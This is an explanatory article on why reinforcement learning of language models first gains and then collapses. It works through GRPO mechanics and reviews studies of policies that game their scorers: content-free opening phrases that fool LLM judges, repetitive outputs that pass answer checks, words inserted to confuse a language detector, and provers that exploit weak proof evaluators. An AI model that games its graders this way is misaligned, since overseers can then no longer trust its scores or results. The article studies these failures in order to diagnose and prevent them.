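# Early gains followed by collapse in reinforcement learning of language models: overfitting to spurious features of rewarded outputs

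## How reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, and what a rise and collapse looks like

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a scoring procedure marks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now routinely use this method as a late stage in building models for mathematics and programming, and it usually raises accuracy. In some runs, however, accuracy rises for a few dozen or a few hundred training steps and then falls, occasionally to almost nothing. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen-2.5-7B practised programming problems. Its success rate on the measure used for reward rose from 25% to 81% in the first fifty steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

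Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. One proposed explanation is a kind of overfitting. Besides the reasoning that makes them right, rewarded answers have incidental features, such as brevity, repetition, or a stock opening phrase. If training reinforces these features along with the reasoning, they can spread until they displace it. Other researchers attribute the collapse to noise in the updates, or to the loss of alternative ways of solving a problem. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what happens in a training step.

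### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because, given any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A complete answer sampled from the policy is called a rollout, or trajectory. For each problem in a batch, the policy generates a group of rollouts, which differ because the sampling is random. Groups usually contain 8 or 16 rollouts, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

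A scorer then gives each rollout a reward. The scorer can be a learned model of human preferences, another language model with a marking scheme, or a simple program. When the scorer is an automatic check, usually of the final answer against an answer key, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A typical reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the text before the answer.

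Next the algorithm turns rewards into weights. A popular method for reasoning tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout with the others in its group. If the G rollouts for one problem earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the weight of rollout i, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

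where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (The calculation divides by the group size, as in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026). Code that divides by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

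At the end of the step, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters. For every token in every rollout, it finds the direction of parameter change that would make that token more likely, multiplies it by the rollout's advantage, and adds up the results. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The next step samples from the updated policy, so whatever the update made more common appears in more rollouts and has more chances to earn reward.

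If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out. The formula also gives rare successes large weights. With one correct rollout in eight, that rollout's advantage is about +2.65; with seven correct in eight, each gets only +0.38. So if the only answer a scorer passes on a hard problem is a bad one, that answer gets the largest positive weight that a group of eight can produce. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation for this kind of reason. The lone success would then get +0.875, but the signal would also be weaker on hard problems where the lone success was real.

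### Every token gets the same credit

A token's advantage does not depend on its position in the rollout. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When reward arrives only at the end, the return from every position is the same final reward, and the same group mean is subtracted from it, so every token gets the same advantage. In the example above, a correct rollout might consist of a polite preamble, one decisive factorisation, a sentence repeated three times and the answer, and every token in it would get an advantage of +1.73.

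The algorithm relies on averaging to resolve this. The pushes on a phrase that appears in all eight rollouts roughly cancel, while a phrase in both correct rollouts and one wrong one has a net weight of about +2.9. If the phrase did nothing to make the answers correct, it is a spurious feature, meaning a property that correlates with reward in the training samples without causing correctness. Chance associations should average out over thousands of groups, but systematic ones will remain, such as those created by a scorer that gives higher scores to answers containing a certain phrase.

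Mishra and colleagues suggest that shared credit makes a model learn successful answers as templates, which it reproduces whole and cannot easily recombine. This is their interpretation, and their experiments, which measure gradients on grade-school arithmetic, do not test it.

The standard GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a short rollout gets more weight than one in a long rollout. With an advantage of +1.73, each token of a 50-token bare answer gets a weight of 0.035, and each token of a 1,000-token derivation gets 0.0017. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, conclude that this favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. They think the effect in GRPO is modest, because rewarded and penalised rollouts contribute about equally to a step. The effect was much larger in their runs with a related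 algorithm, GSPO, which measures policy change over the whole sequence.

### Clipping, the KL penalty and entropy

Most recipes limit how fast the policy can change. Clipping does this token by token. The algorithm divides a token's current probability by its probability when the rollout was sampled, and it ignores further pushes in the desired direction once this ratio leaves a band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a rewarded token that had probability 0.10 stops receiving upward pushes above 0.12, and a penalised one stops receiving downward pushes below 0.08. But the next batch of rollouts comes from the updated policy and the ratio starts again from 1, so clipping doesn't limit how much the policy can change over many batches.

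The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The algorithm measures the difference between the two models' probabilities with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence and subtracts a small multiple of it from the objective. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models have turned the penalty off. In *CPGD* (2025), which trained a seven-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, almost all the baseline algorithms collapsed when they used clipping without the penalty. Adding the penalty doesn't always prevent collapse. Lin used one with weight 0.05 in a set of 50-step runs, and the success rate in the first run still reached 100% and then fell to 7% by the end.

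Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices of next token are. It is zero when the policy is certain and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when two tokens are equally likely. Many engineers treat a fall in entropy as a warning sign, since a policy that always writes the same thing has stopped exploring, but this sign is unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises that low entropy while validation accuracy is still climbing means sharpening and is no reason to stop a run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports two failures of OLMo models under random rewards in which entropy moved in opposite directions. With a broad mix of training prompts, entropy rose sharply around step 400 as scores on all the tests collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, it fell, and only the mathematics score collapsed.

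### How researchers measure the result

Training reward is the average score the scorer gives rollouts on the practice problems. Validation accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out problems, checked against a trusted answer key. The two can diverge because the policy has learned things about the practice problems that do not carry over to other problems, or because the scorer rewards something other than correctness.

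Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, measured from one sampled answer per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem solved one time in eight has a pass@8 of 66% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. The two measures can diverge, as they did when Chen and colleagues trained a mathematics model for twenty passes through its problems (epochs). Between the fifth and the twentieth epoch, its pass@1, averaged over two hard benchmarks, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had lost some solutions that it used to find occasionally, and this loss did not show up in pass@1.

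Five mathematics benchmarks recur in this literature:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- AMC: problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest with 15 questions to a paper, so that one question moves a score a long way.
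- OlympiadBench: problems at the level of national and international olympiads.

### The shapes of the curves

The mildest outcome is a plateau. In the run by Chen and colleagues, success on the training problems kept rising after the fifth epoch, from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. Accuracy can stay flat even as the set of problems the model solves changes. In *RLoop* (2025), the policy kept learning to solve new validation problems but forgot old ones at a growing rate, until gains and losses roughly balanced.

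In a gradual decline, validation performance falls from its peak while training reward stays high or climbs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a slight decline in a model trained to write programs with machine-checked proofs. Its validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430 and ended at 0.539, with training reward at 0.752. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a more serious decline in a model whose medical answers were scored against a list of criteria. An independent "gold" score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score used for training reached 72%.

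Collapse is a large and lasting fall in performance after an earlier gain, and it comes in two forms. In the first, training reward stays high, so the reward alone doesn't reveal the fall. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over successive rounds of training while its scores on outside tests of research tasks collapsed.

In the second form, the reward falls too. Lin's programming run is one example. Another is a run in *CIGPO* (2026), in which a model answered questions over several turns of reading evidence. More and more of the model's outputs were badly formatted, until every rollout received the minimum score of −2.0. Similar breakdowns are common in models that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) lists several systems whose reward dropped abruptly, often after a slower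 decline.

The border between decline and collapse is a matter of convention. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, are unusual in fixing one in advance. They call a run collapsed when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps and the reasoning also shrinks below a set length, 500 tokens for MATH-500. The length condition suits their experiment, which gave correct answers a bonus for being short, and would miss collapses of other kinds. Their two runs with identical settings and different random seeds show how little warning there can be:

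| Step | Run 1: accuracy on MATH-500 | Run 1: mean tokens | Run 2: accuracy on MATH-500 | Run 2: mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 200 | 86.2% | 5,142 | 87.8% | 4,753 |
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% | 3,937 | 80.6% | 1,634 |
| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 2,571 | 55.8% | 984 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

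In the second run, accuracy collapsed without ever rising above its starting point. The answers had halved in length by step 400, when accuracy was still the same as at step 200.

### What "irreversible" can mean

Papers often call a collapse irreversible, which can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the run does not recover if training continues unchanged. The *CIGPO* run has a clear mechanism for this. Once all rollouts earn the same penalty, all advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the policy. A KL penalty, if the recipe has one, would still pull the policy back towards the reference model, but it would not teach the policy anything about the task.

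A stronger claim is that the collapsed model does not recover even under changed settings, such as a lower learning rate or a different reward. That would mean the damage is in the parameters. The strongest claim is that going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the fall does not help either. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) assert this about GRPO runs on large models in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, which introduced GSPO, and add that changing the clipping range or the training problems did not help. They report this as experience and show no run. If a healthy checkpoint collapsed again under the same recipe, that would suggest that the recipe is at fault. The checkpoint would have to fail under a sound recipe to suggest that the harm predated the visible fall. Experiments that did restart runs have had mixed results, and even some collapsed checkpoints recovered,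 as in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026).

### The spurious-feature explanation and its predictions

The explanation starts with a feature that is more common in reward-positive trajectories than in the rest but does not make answers correct. Reward-positive trajectories are rollouts with a positive advantage, whether or not their reasoning was sound. Because all tokens in a rollout share its advantage, updates make the feature more likely. Accuracy rises at first because the same updates also reinforce useful reasoning and simple habits such as stating the answer legibly. As the feature spreads, it replaces reasoning, and validation accuracy falls.

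This makes four predictions that a documented case can bear out or contradict:

1. A feature that one can name and count spreads among the rewarded outputs before accuracy falls.
2. Withholding reward for that feature, with everything else unchanged, prevents the fall.
3. Training reward holds up while validation accuracy falls, because the feature still pays.
4. The fall shows on several benchmarks, because a habit of writing carries over from one set of problems to another.

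A fall across benchmarks is weak evidence about the cause of a collapse, because almost any damage to a model would produce one. It mainly rules out a quirk of one test. The order of events is better evidence, and an experiment that changes the reward is better still. The runs by Lee and colleagues show why order alone is not enough. In the run that collapsed, answers became shorter before accuracy fell. But answers in the stable run also lost 59% of their length, and accuracy there dropped by only about four points. If shortness was the cause, it did harm only past some point. The experimenters had also chosen to reward short answers.

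The prediction about training reward exposes a gap in the explanation. If the scorer is exact and the feature starts to displace reasoning, wrong answers become more common. They receive no reward, and in groups that also contain correct answers, their negative advantages should make the feature less common again. A spurious feature can keep spreading if the scorer keeps rewarding it, or if it is rewarded on the training problems but fails elsewhere. Where the training reward collapses, as in Lin's run, something else must have stopped the correction, perhaps updates too large to undo or groups with no correct answers left. Lin proposes that the policy narrowed around "brittle reward-correlated patterns", which is close to the spurious-feature account, but presents this as an interpretation of the curve.

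Researchers commonly infer overfitting from reward curves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, for example, cites validation reward below training reward as its evidence of overfitting. But the same curve can have several causes. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) list four failures that cannot be distinguished from a reward curve alone: training and held-out reward diverging, groups whose rewards are all equal, a policy concentrated on too few outputs, and unstable updates. They log separate quantities for each.

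Published explanations of collapse are just as varied. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the ratios used in clipping, which they say add noise that builds up over long answers. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy drop abruptly in two model families under five training recipes, one with a KL penalty. They argue that training concentrates the policy on a single solution strategy per problem until it can no longer sustain its accuracy. On their account, accuracy can collapse without any spurious feature, even if the remaining strategy is sound. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to read the rewarded outputs from before the collapse and, preferably, do a second run in which the suspected feature earns no reward.

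## Runs in which the scorer passed bad outputs

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, examined the outputs that earned reward just before a collapse. They then tried training without rewarding the ones they suspected, but the model still collapsed. This is probably the best-documented case of an incidental feature spreading before a collapse, but it is hard to interpret because the remedy failed.

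### Repetition that passed the answer check

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of reward. An answer check gave +1 when the final answer matched the key, and a process reward model gave a separate reward by scoring the solution step by step. They had trained the process reward model on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Only about 800 of the 8,000 training problems had an answer key, so the rest received only the process reward. In the run that collapsed, the researchers had also doubled the process rewards.

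Each training step used 512 rollouts, eight for each of 64 problems, and made one update. A rollout could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the researchers logged how many hit that limit. They also computed a repetition score from the stretches of text that recur word for word, and called an output highly repetitive if it scored above 0.2. Because they kept separate counts for outputs marked correct and outputs marked wrong, the order of events is visible:

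- **Up to step 360**, wrong outputs were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, with no collapse. No correct output hit the length limit or was highly repetitive.
- **At step 361**, both kinds appeared among the correct outputs for the first time.
- **At step 365**, rewards and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply.
- **Until step 380**, length and repetition kept rising steeply in correct and wrong outputs alike.

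So the policy was already prone to looping before step 361, but the looping outputs had wrong answers and the answer check penalized them. Then some began to pass. An output that reaches the length limit can pass only if the checker finds the right answer before the cutoff, so the model had presumably given the answer and then kept repeating itself. If so, the checker judged the answer correctly but could not penalize the rest of the text, and thousands of repeated tokens received positive weight.

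*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a similar sequence of events in models trained with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 to judge written proofs. Accuracy occasionally dropped suddenly, and output length changed sharply at the same time. Just before the drop became obvious, the reasoning often looked odd, though the final verdict could still be correct.

### Why withholding the reward did not help

As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues gave highly repetitive "correct" outputs a reward of 0 instead of +1. They report that this did not help much, because the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which a word-for-word measure cannot detect. If they are right, the spurious-feature explanation could still be correct, but its second prediction becomes hard to test, because whenever a remedy fails, a defender can say that the feature has changed its form. Ruling that out would require an independent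 measure of the new form, which their repetition score cannot provide. A language model that judges fluency, which *ProofVerifier* used during training, might provide one.

As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the remedy removed the +1 from the answer check, which was available for only about six of the 64 problems in an average batch. It kept the doubled process rewards. The process reward model could not detect endless repetition, which the researchers attributed to a lack of such examples in its training data. Repetitive outputs may therefore have kept earning reward on most problems, which would mean the experiment did not really withhold reward for repetition.

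It is also possible that the repetition was a symptom of some other problem. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* includes an experiment with step-level rewards that did not come from a learned scorer. For each segment of a solution, the researchers sampled continuations, checked their final answers, and rewarded the segment by how much it raised the chance of success. This reward made no appreciable difference to accuracy at weights up to 1, but at a weight of 5 accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Output length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs, while entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58 and the policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Too much weight on step rewards can evidently halve a model's accuracy without making its outputs much longer. Cheng and colleagues' run also had enlarged step rewards, and it went from the first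 repetitive "correct" outputs to collapse in five updates, so something may already have been wrong by step 360. Restarting from the checkpoint at step 350 with the process rewards switched off would be a good test of this.

A model can learn to evade a detector and still become more accurate. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Accuracy improved after a slow start. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. The inserted words were a spurious feature, and they spread because they earned reward. But they earned it only when the answer was also correct, so the model still had to solve the problem.

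### A judge that accepted the opening words of a solution

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the policy earned reward without solving problems. The scorer was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, which compared each output with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During training, outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply. The outputs had become phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the scorer consistently marked them correct.

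To measure how widespread the weakness was, the researchers then submitted each of ten inputs with no content as the answer to every problem in five test sets. Some inputs were stock openings, and others were little more than punctuation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-Instruct accepted one of the openings on roughly 60% to 90% of problems. On a set of questions from mixed subjects, the average acceptance rate over all ten inputs was 51.4% for the Qwen judge, 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4. Specialised verifiers usually made this error less often, but one accepted a near-empty input on 66.8% of MATH problems.

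On the mixed-subject questions, the Qwen judge wrongly passed the most effective stock phrase 70.5% of the time. A policy that can solve 40% of the problems would earn an average reward of 0.40 by attempting them and about 0.70 by writing that phrase. Once the policy samples the phrase, training will favour it, and little will then correct the policy, because a group whose outputs all pass produces no update.

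Zhao and colleagues addressed this by retraining the judge. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the ten inputs, although none of the ten was among the new examples. The smaller judge, with seven billion parameters, still agreed closely with human markers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped a good deal, but asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, did not reliably help. These tests used a fixed list of inputs, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and Cheng and colleagues' experience with near-synonyms is a reason for caution.

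### A search agent with five rewards

A scorer can also pass bad outputs because it rewards several things at once. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main part was F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The others were a bonus if the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages, and deductions for the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed commands. The bonus and deductions applied whether or not the answer was right.

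The share of held-out questions on which the agent's answer exactly matched the reference, averaged over several data sets, fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. By then the training score had risen to about 0.50, and the measure of grounding in the retrieved text was about 88%. Around step 1,302, outputs reached the length limit and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the cause.

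Verma says the agent learned to look diligent by making many searches and giving answers that seemed well supported. The log fits the claim about answers but not the one about searches, since the agent was making about one search per question at step 1,000. An agent that avoided the deductions and copied words from whatever it had retrieved would produce the same figures. The size of the drop is also uncertain. Many of the early tests in the book used about 36 questions per data set. If these averages come from such tests on the six data sets that Verma reports elsewhere, the fall of 6.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors, and chance could account for part of it.

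The remedy was to make the other four parts depend on correctness:

$$\text{reward} = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{bonus} - \text{deductions})$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier F₁σ(F₁) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F₁ of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer therefore gains nothing from being well grounded. Verma reports that the agent stopped trading accuracy for the other rewards.

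Verma's follow-up runs complicate what looks like a successful test of the second prediction. A run with the plain sum, which kept the book's other stabilising measures, did worse than the full recipe and declined, but it did not collapse. When Verma rewarded F1 alone, which should have removed the incentive entirely, the agent made far more searches than it needed and the run collapsed. Verma stopped it at about step 600. Rewarding F1 alone also removed the deductions that had kept searching in check, so this run did not isolate the effect of removing a spurious feature. Verma suggests that a mixture of rewards protects a run because the different rewards rarely stop distinguishing between outputs at the same time. This is plausible, but a handful of runs cannot establish it. The results do at least show that the plain sum was neither sufficient nor necessary for a collapse.

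### Rewards for steps instead of answers

Process reward models have produced several other failures, and how the algorithm combines the step scores has a large effect. The conventional method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose a solution has three planning steps, each scored +0.9, followed by two faulty calculations scored −0.6 and −0.2. Before any baseline is subtracted, the five steps get credits of +1.9, +1.0, +0.1, −0.8 and −0.2, so the update makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, the run collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% over five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before this training. Outputs from such training discussed how to solve the problem but never solved it.

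Cheng and colleagues instead credit a solution according to its worst step. In the example, the first four steps would each get −0.6 and the last would get 0, so planning would gain nothing from the later failure. Training was then stable for much longer, and accuracy rose well above the starting point. But at about step 270 the answer-check score, which the researchers logged without using it as a reward, fell sharply while the process reward went up. The outputs had become irrelevant pleasantries or were empty. The researchers blame the design of the scorer, which processes text from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything will follow. They saw this collapse in every run that used process rewards alone. Adding the answer check on a tenth of the problems prevented it, at least with process rewards at their normal strength.

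*VeriGate* (2026) argues more generally that if the reward is simply the process model's score, the policy can raise its reward by producing generic patterns that that model scores highly, whether or not they make answers more accurate.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reports a particularly severe case with a frozen process reward model (one that is not updated during training). The policy was supposed to put its final answer in a box, a standard format that lets the checker find it. After GRPO training on the process reward, the policy produced only about one box per 200 outputs, and accuracy was 4.3%. Adding the ordinary reward for correct answers did not help, and accuracy was 4.0%.

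If at most 0.5% of outputs contained a box, most of the 4.3% that counted as correct did not, so the checker must have been accepting some unboxed answers. The loss of accuracy therefore can't be explained by a model that still solved the problems and a checker that rejected every unboxed answer. The same process model did no harm when the researchers used it only as a baseline, a quantity that the algorithm subtracts from the answer reward. This is good evidence that the damage came from letting the policy earn the process score, and not from a defect in the rest of the training code. It does not show that the missing box caused the loss of accuracy, since both could have resulted from the same change in what the model was writing.

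A milder problem in the same project allowed a cleaner test. The default answer check was lenient: if it found no box, it took the last number in the output. Some runs with ordinary GRPO gradually stopped using boxes, so the researchers retrained with a strict check that rewarded only boxed answers. In one study of Qwen3-0.6B with twelve random seeds, this raised accuracy under the strict check by 41 and 21 points for two seeds that had previously drifted. The drift never occurred in 2,196 evaluations of runs with the strict reward, and accuracy under the lenient check did not suffer. So withholding reward from a specific habit can eliminate it. But this habit was easy to detect without error, and most of the lost accuracy came from missing boxes rather than wrong answers. One run drifted until 99% of its outputs hit the length limit, yet it scored 42.5% under the lenient check, compared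 with an average of 48.7% for its group.

### Proof evaluators that grew less accurate

The judge and the process reward models had weaknesses before training began. The next experiment measured how a scorer's error rate changed as the policy trained against it. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up the training of a model that writes formal proofs. Lean, a program that checks such proofs exactly, took about 420 seconds to check the 1,024 proofs in each training step. They trained neural networks to predict Lean's verdicts and ran them alongside it. When a network had finished, they kept the verdicts Lean had returned, cancelled the remaining checks and used the network's predictions instead.

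They compared three evaluators. The first was ModernBERT, a classifier with 395 million parameters. The second was an eight-billion-parameter model that answers true or false. The third was a two-stage evaluator, which accepts a proof only if both the true-or-false model and another model that predicts Lean's error messages accept it. With each evaluator, they trained the same eight-billion-parameter prover, using the same data and settings. Afterwards they used Lean to check all the proofs from three of the training steps. The last column of the table below gives the prover's success rate on miniF2F, a set of 488 formalised competition problems, after one pass through the data (about 170 steps). The rate before training was 53.8%.

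| Source of reward | Invalid proofs accepted by the evaluator, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | miniF2F, one attempt per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean only | – | – | – | 62.4% |
| Lean and two-stage evaluator | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Lean and true-or-false model | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

All three evaluators became more permissive towards the prover's output, though their parameters did not change, because the prover had moved towards proofs that they misjudged. With ModernBERT as the evaluator, the prover ended up worse than it started, and its success rate with 32 attempts per problem also fell, from 72.8% to 63.1%. Milikic and colleagues consider this consistent with the policy exploiting the evaluator's errors. The loss was smaller than in the other runs, and there may have been no early gain, since the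 researchers tested the prover only before and after training.

The results also show that an evaluator's accuracy on other models' proofs can reveal little about how it will perform during training. On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the two-stage evaluator was right 87.8% of the time and the true-or-false model 83.1%. But at step 250, the shares of invalid proofs they accepted differed by 45 points. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which concerns models that grade themselves, notes that an evaluator has to be well calibrated on what the current policy writes, and that a held-out set does not test this. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which systematic false positives caused collapses that overall error rates did not predict.

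However, a rising error rate does not always do visible damage. By step 125, the two-stage evaluator was accepting over a quarter of invalid proofs, but the prover still did as well as with Lean alone. A second run with a different random seed reached 62.7%. The prover reached 59.0% even with the two-stage evaluator and no Lean.

Milikic and colleagues do not identify a feature that the bad proofs had in common, but one candidate is that Lean was slow to check them. A bad proof earned nothing if Lean rejected it before ModernBERT finished, but was almost certain to pass if Lean was still checking it. Training could therefore have favoured proofs that take Lean a long time to check. The evidence for this is weak, because the share of proofs that Lean judged in time fell from 36.7% at step 25 to 28.5% at step 125 but then recovered to 33.4%.

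### The runs against the four predictions

The table applies the four predictions to these runs. A dash means that the results above do not settle the point.

| Run | A countable feature spreads first | Withholding reward prevents the fall | Training reward holds up | Several benchmarks fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, doubled process rewards | Yes, by four steps | No, but process rewards continued | No | – |
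| Zhao and colleagues, language-model judge | Feature clear, order not | – | Yes | – |
| Verma, search agent | Feature uncertain | Mixed | At first | Yes, on average |
| *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, frozen process model | Feature clear, order not | Yes, when the score served only as a baseline | – | – |
| Milikic and colleagues, ModernBERT | No feature identified | Yes, with a better evaluator | Probably | – |

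No run meets all four criteria. The language-model judge is the most straightforward case, because the bad outputs are easy to describe and the reason they were rewarded is known. But it is hardly overfitting in the usual sense, where a policy learns an accidental property of good answers as if it caused their success. This policy found outputs that the scorer passed reliably, and it would have kept finding them with any amount of training data. The same is true of the pleasantries that earned high scores from the process reward model.

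The remedies that worked best changed what could earn reward, by using a stricter check, a better evaluator or a process score that served only as a baseline. The attempt to detect one form of bad output and cancel its reward failed. These results support the broader claim that scorer errors cause these failures more than the narrower claim that one feature does.

The collapse at step 365 in Cheng and colleagues' run fits the third prediction least well. Reward fell along with accuracy, whereas it stayed high with the language-model judge. The scorer may have started the collapse by passing repetitive outputs, but this cannot explain why the collapse continued after those outputs began earning less reward. Either a few updates did too much damage for the remaining reward to correct, or the run was already unstable when the scorer passed the first repetitive output.

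## Runs in which the model supplied its own answer key

All the scorers described so far were separate from the policy. But correct answers to hard problems are expensive to collect, so some researchers now reward the policy for agreeing with itself instead. Accuracy often rises at first, sometimes as fast as with a real answer key. Then it usually falls, and in the worst cases the model eventually gives the same answer to every problem. Researchers understand these collapses better than most others because several experiments in 2026 compared runs with and without a suspected cause.

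### Rewards from votes and from confidence

The most common method is a majority vote. The policy writes several rollouts for a problem, a program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one becomes the answer key, called a pseudo-label. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If eight rollouts answer 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7 and 30, each rollout that answered 12 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29, even if the right answer is 7.

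Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own tokens. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a rollout, and another averages their logarithms. A third rewards low entropy. A fourth, self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. All of them are higher when the policy was more confident in its output.

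Both kinds of reward sharpen the policy, meaning that they make its likeliest outputs likelier still. For the majority vote, He and colleagues work out by how much. Suppose that training uses a KL penalty of weight β and runs to its optimum with the pseudo-label held fixed. Every output with the winning answer then has its probability multiplied by c = e^(1/β), and all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A winning answer that starts with probability p ends with

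$$p' = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + 1 - p}$$

Since c is greater than 1, p′ is always greater than p. A real update moves only part of the way from p to p′. When the confidence reward is the logarithm of an output's probability, the same objective raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

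Rewarding answers by vote sharpens the policy's distribution over final answers, while a confidence formula scores whole texts and so sharpens the distribution over texts. An answer that the policy reaches through many differently worded derivations can therefore win the vote but score lower on confidence than a single stock text.

### What sharpening does to accuracy

Suppose a training set has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. On each easy problem, the policy initially gives the right answer 50% of the time, more often than any other answer. On each hard problem, it initially gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The vote always goes to the policy's most likely answer, and each update doubles the weight of outputs that match the vote (c = 2).

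| Updates | Right answer, easy problem | Right answer, hard problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 20.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 12.0% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 1.8% | 58.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 60.0% |

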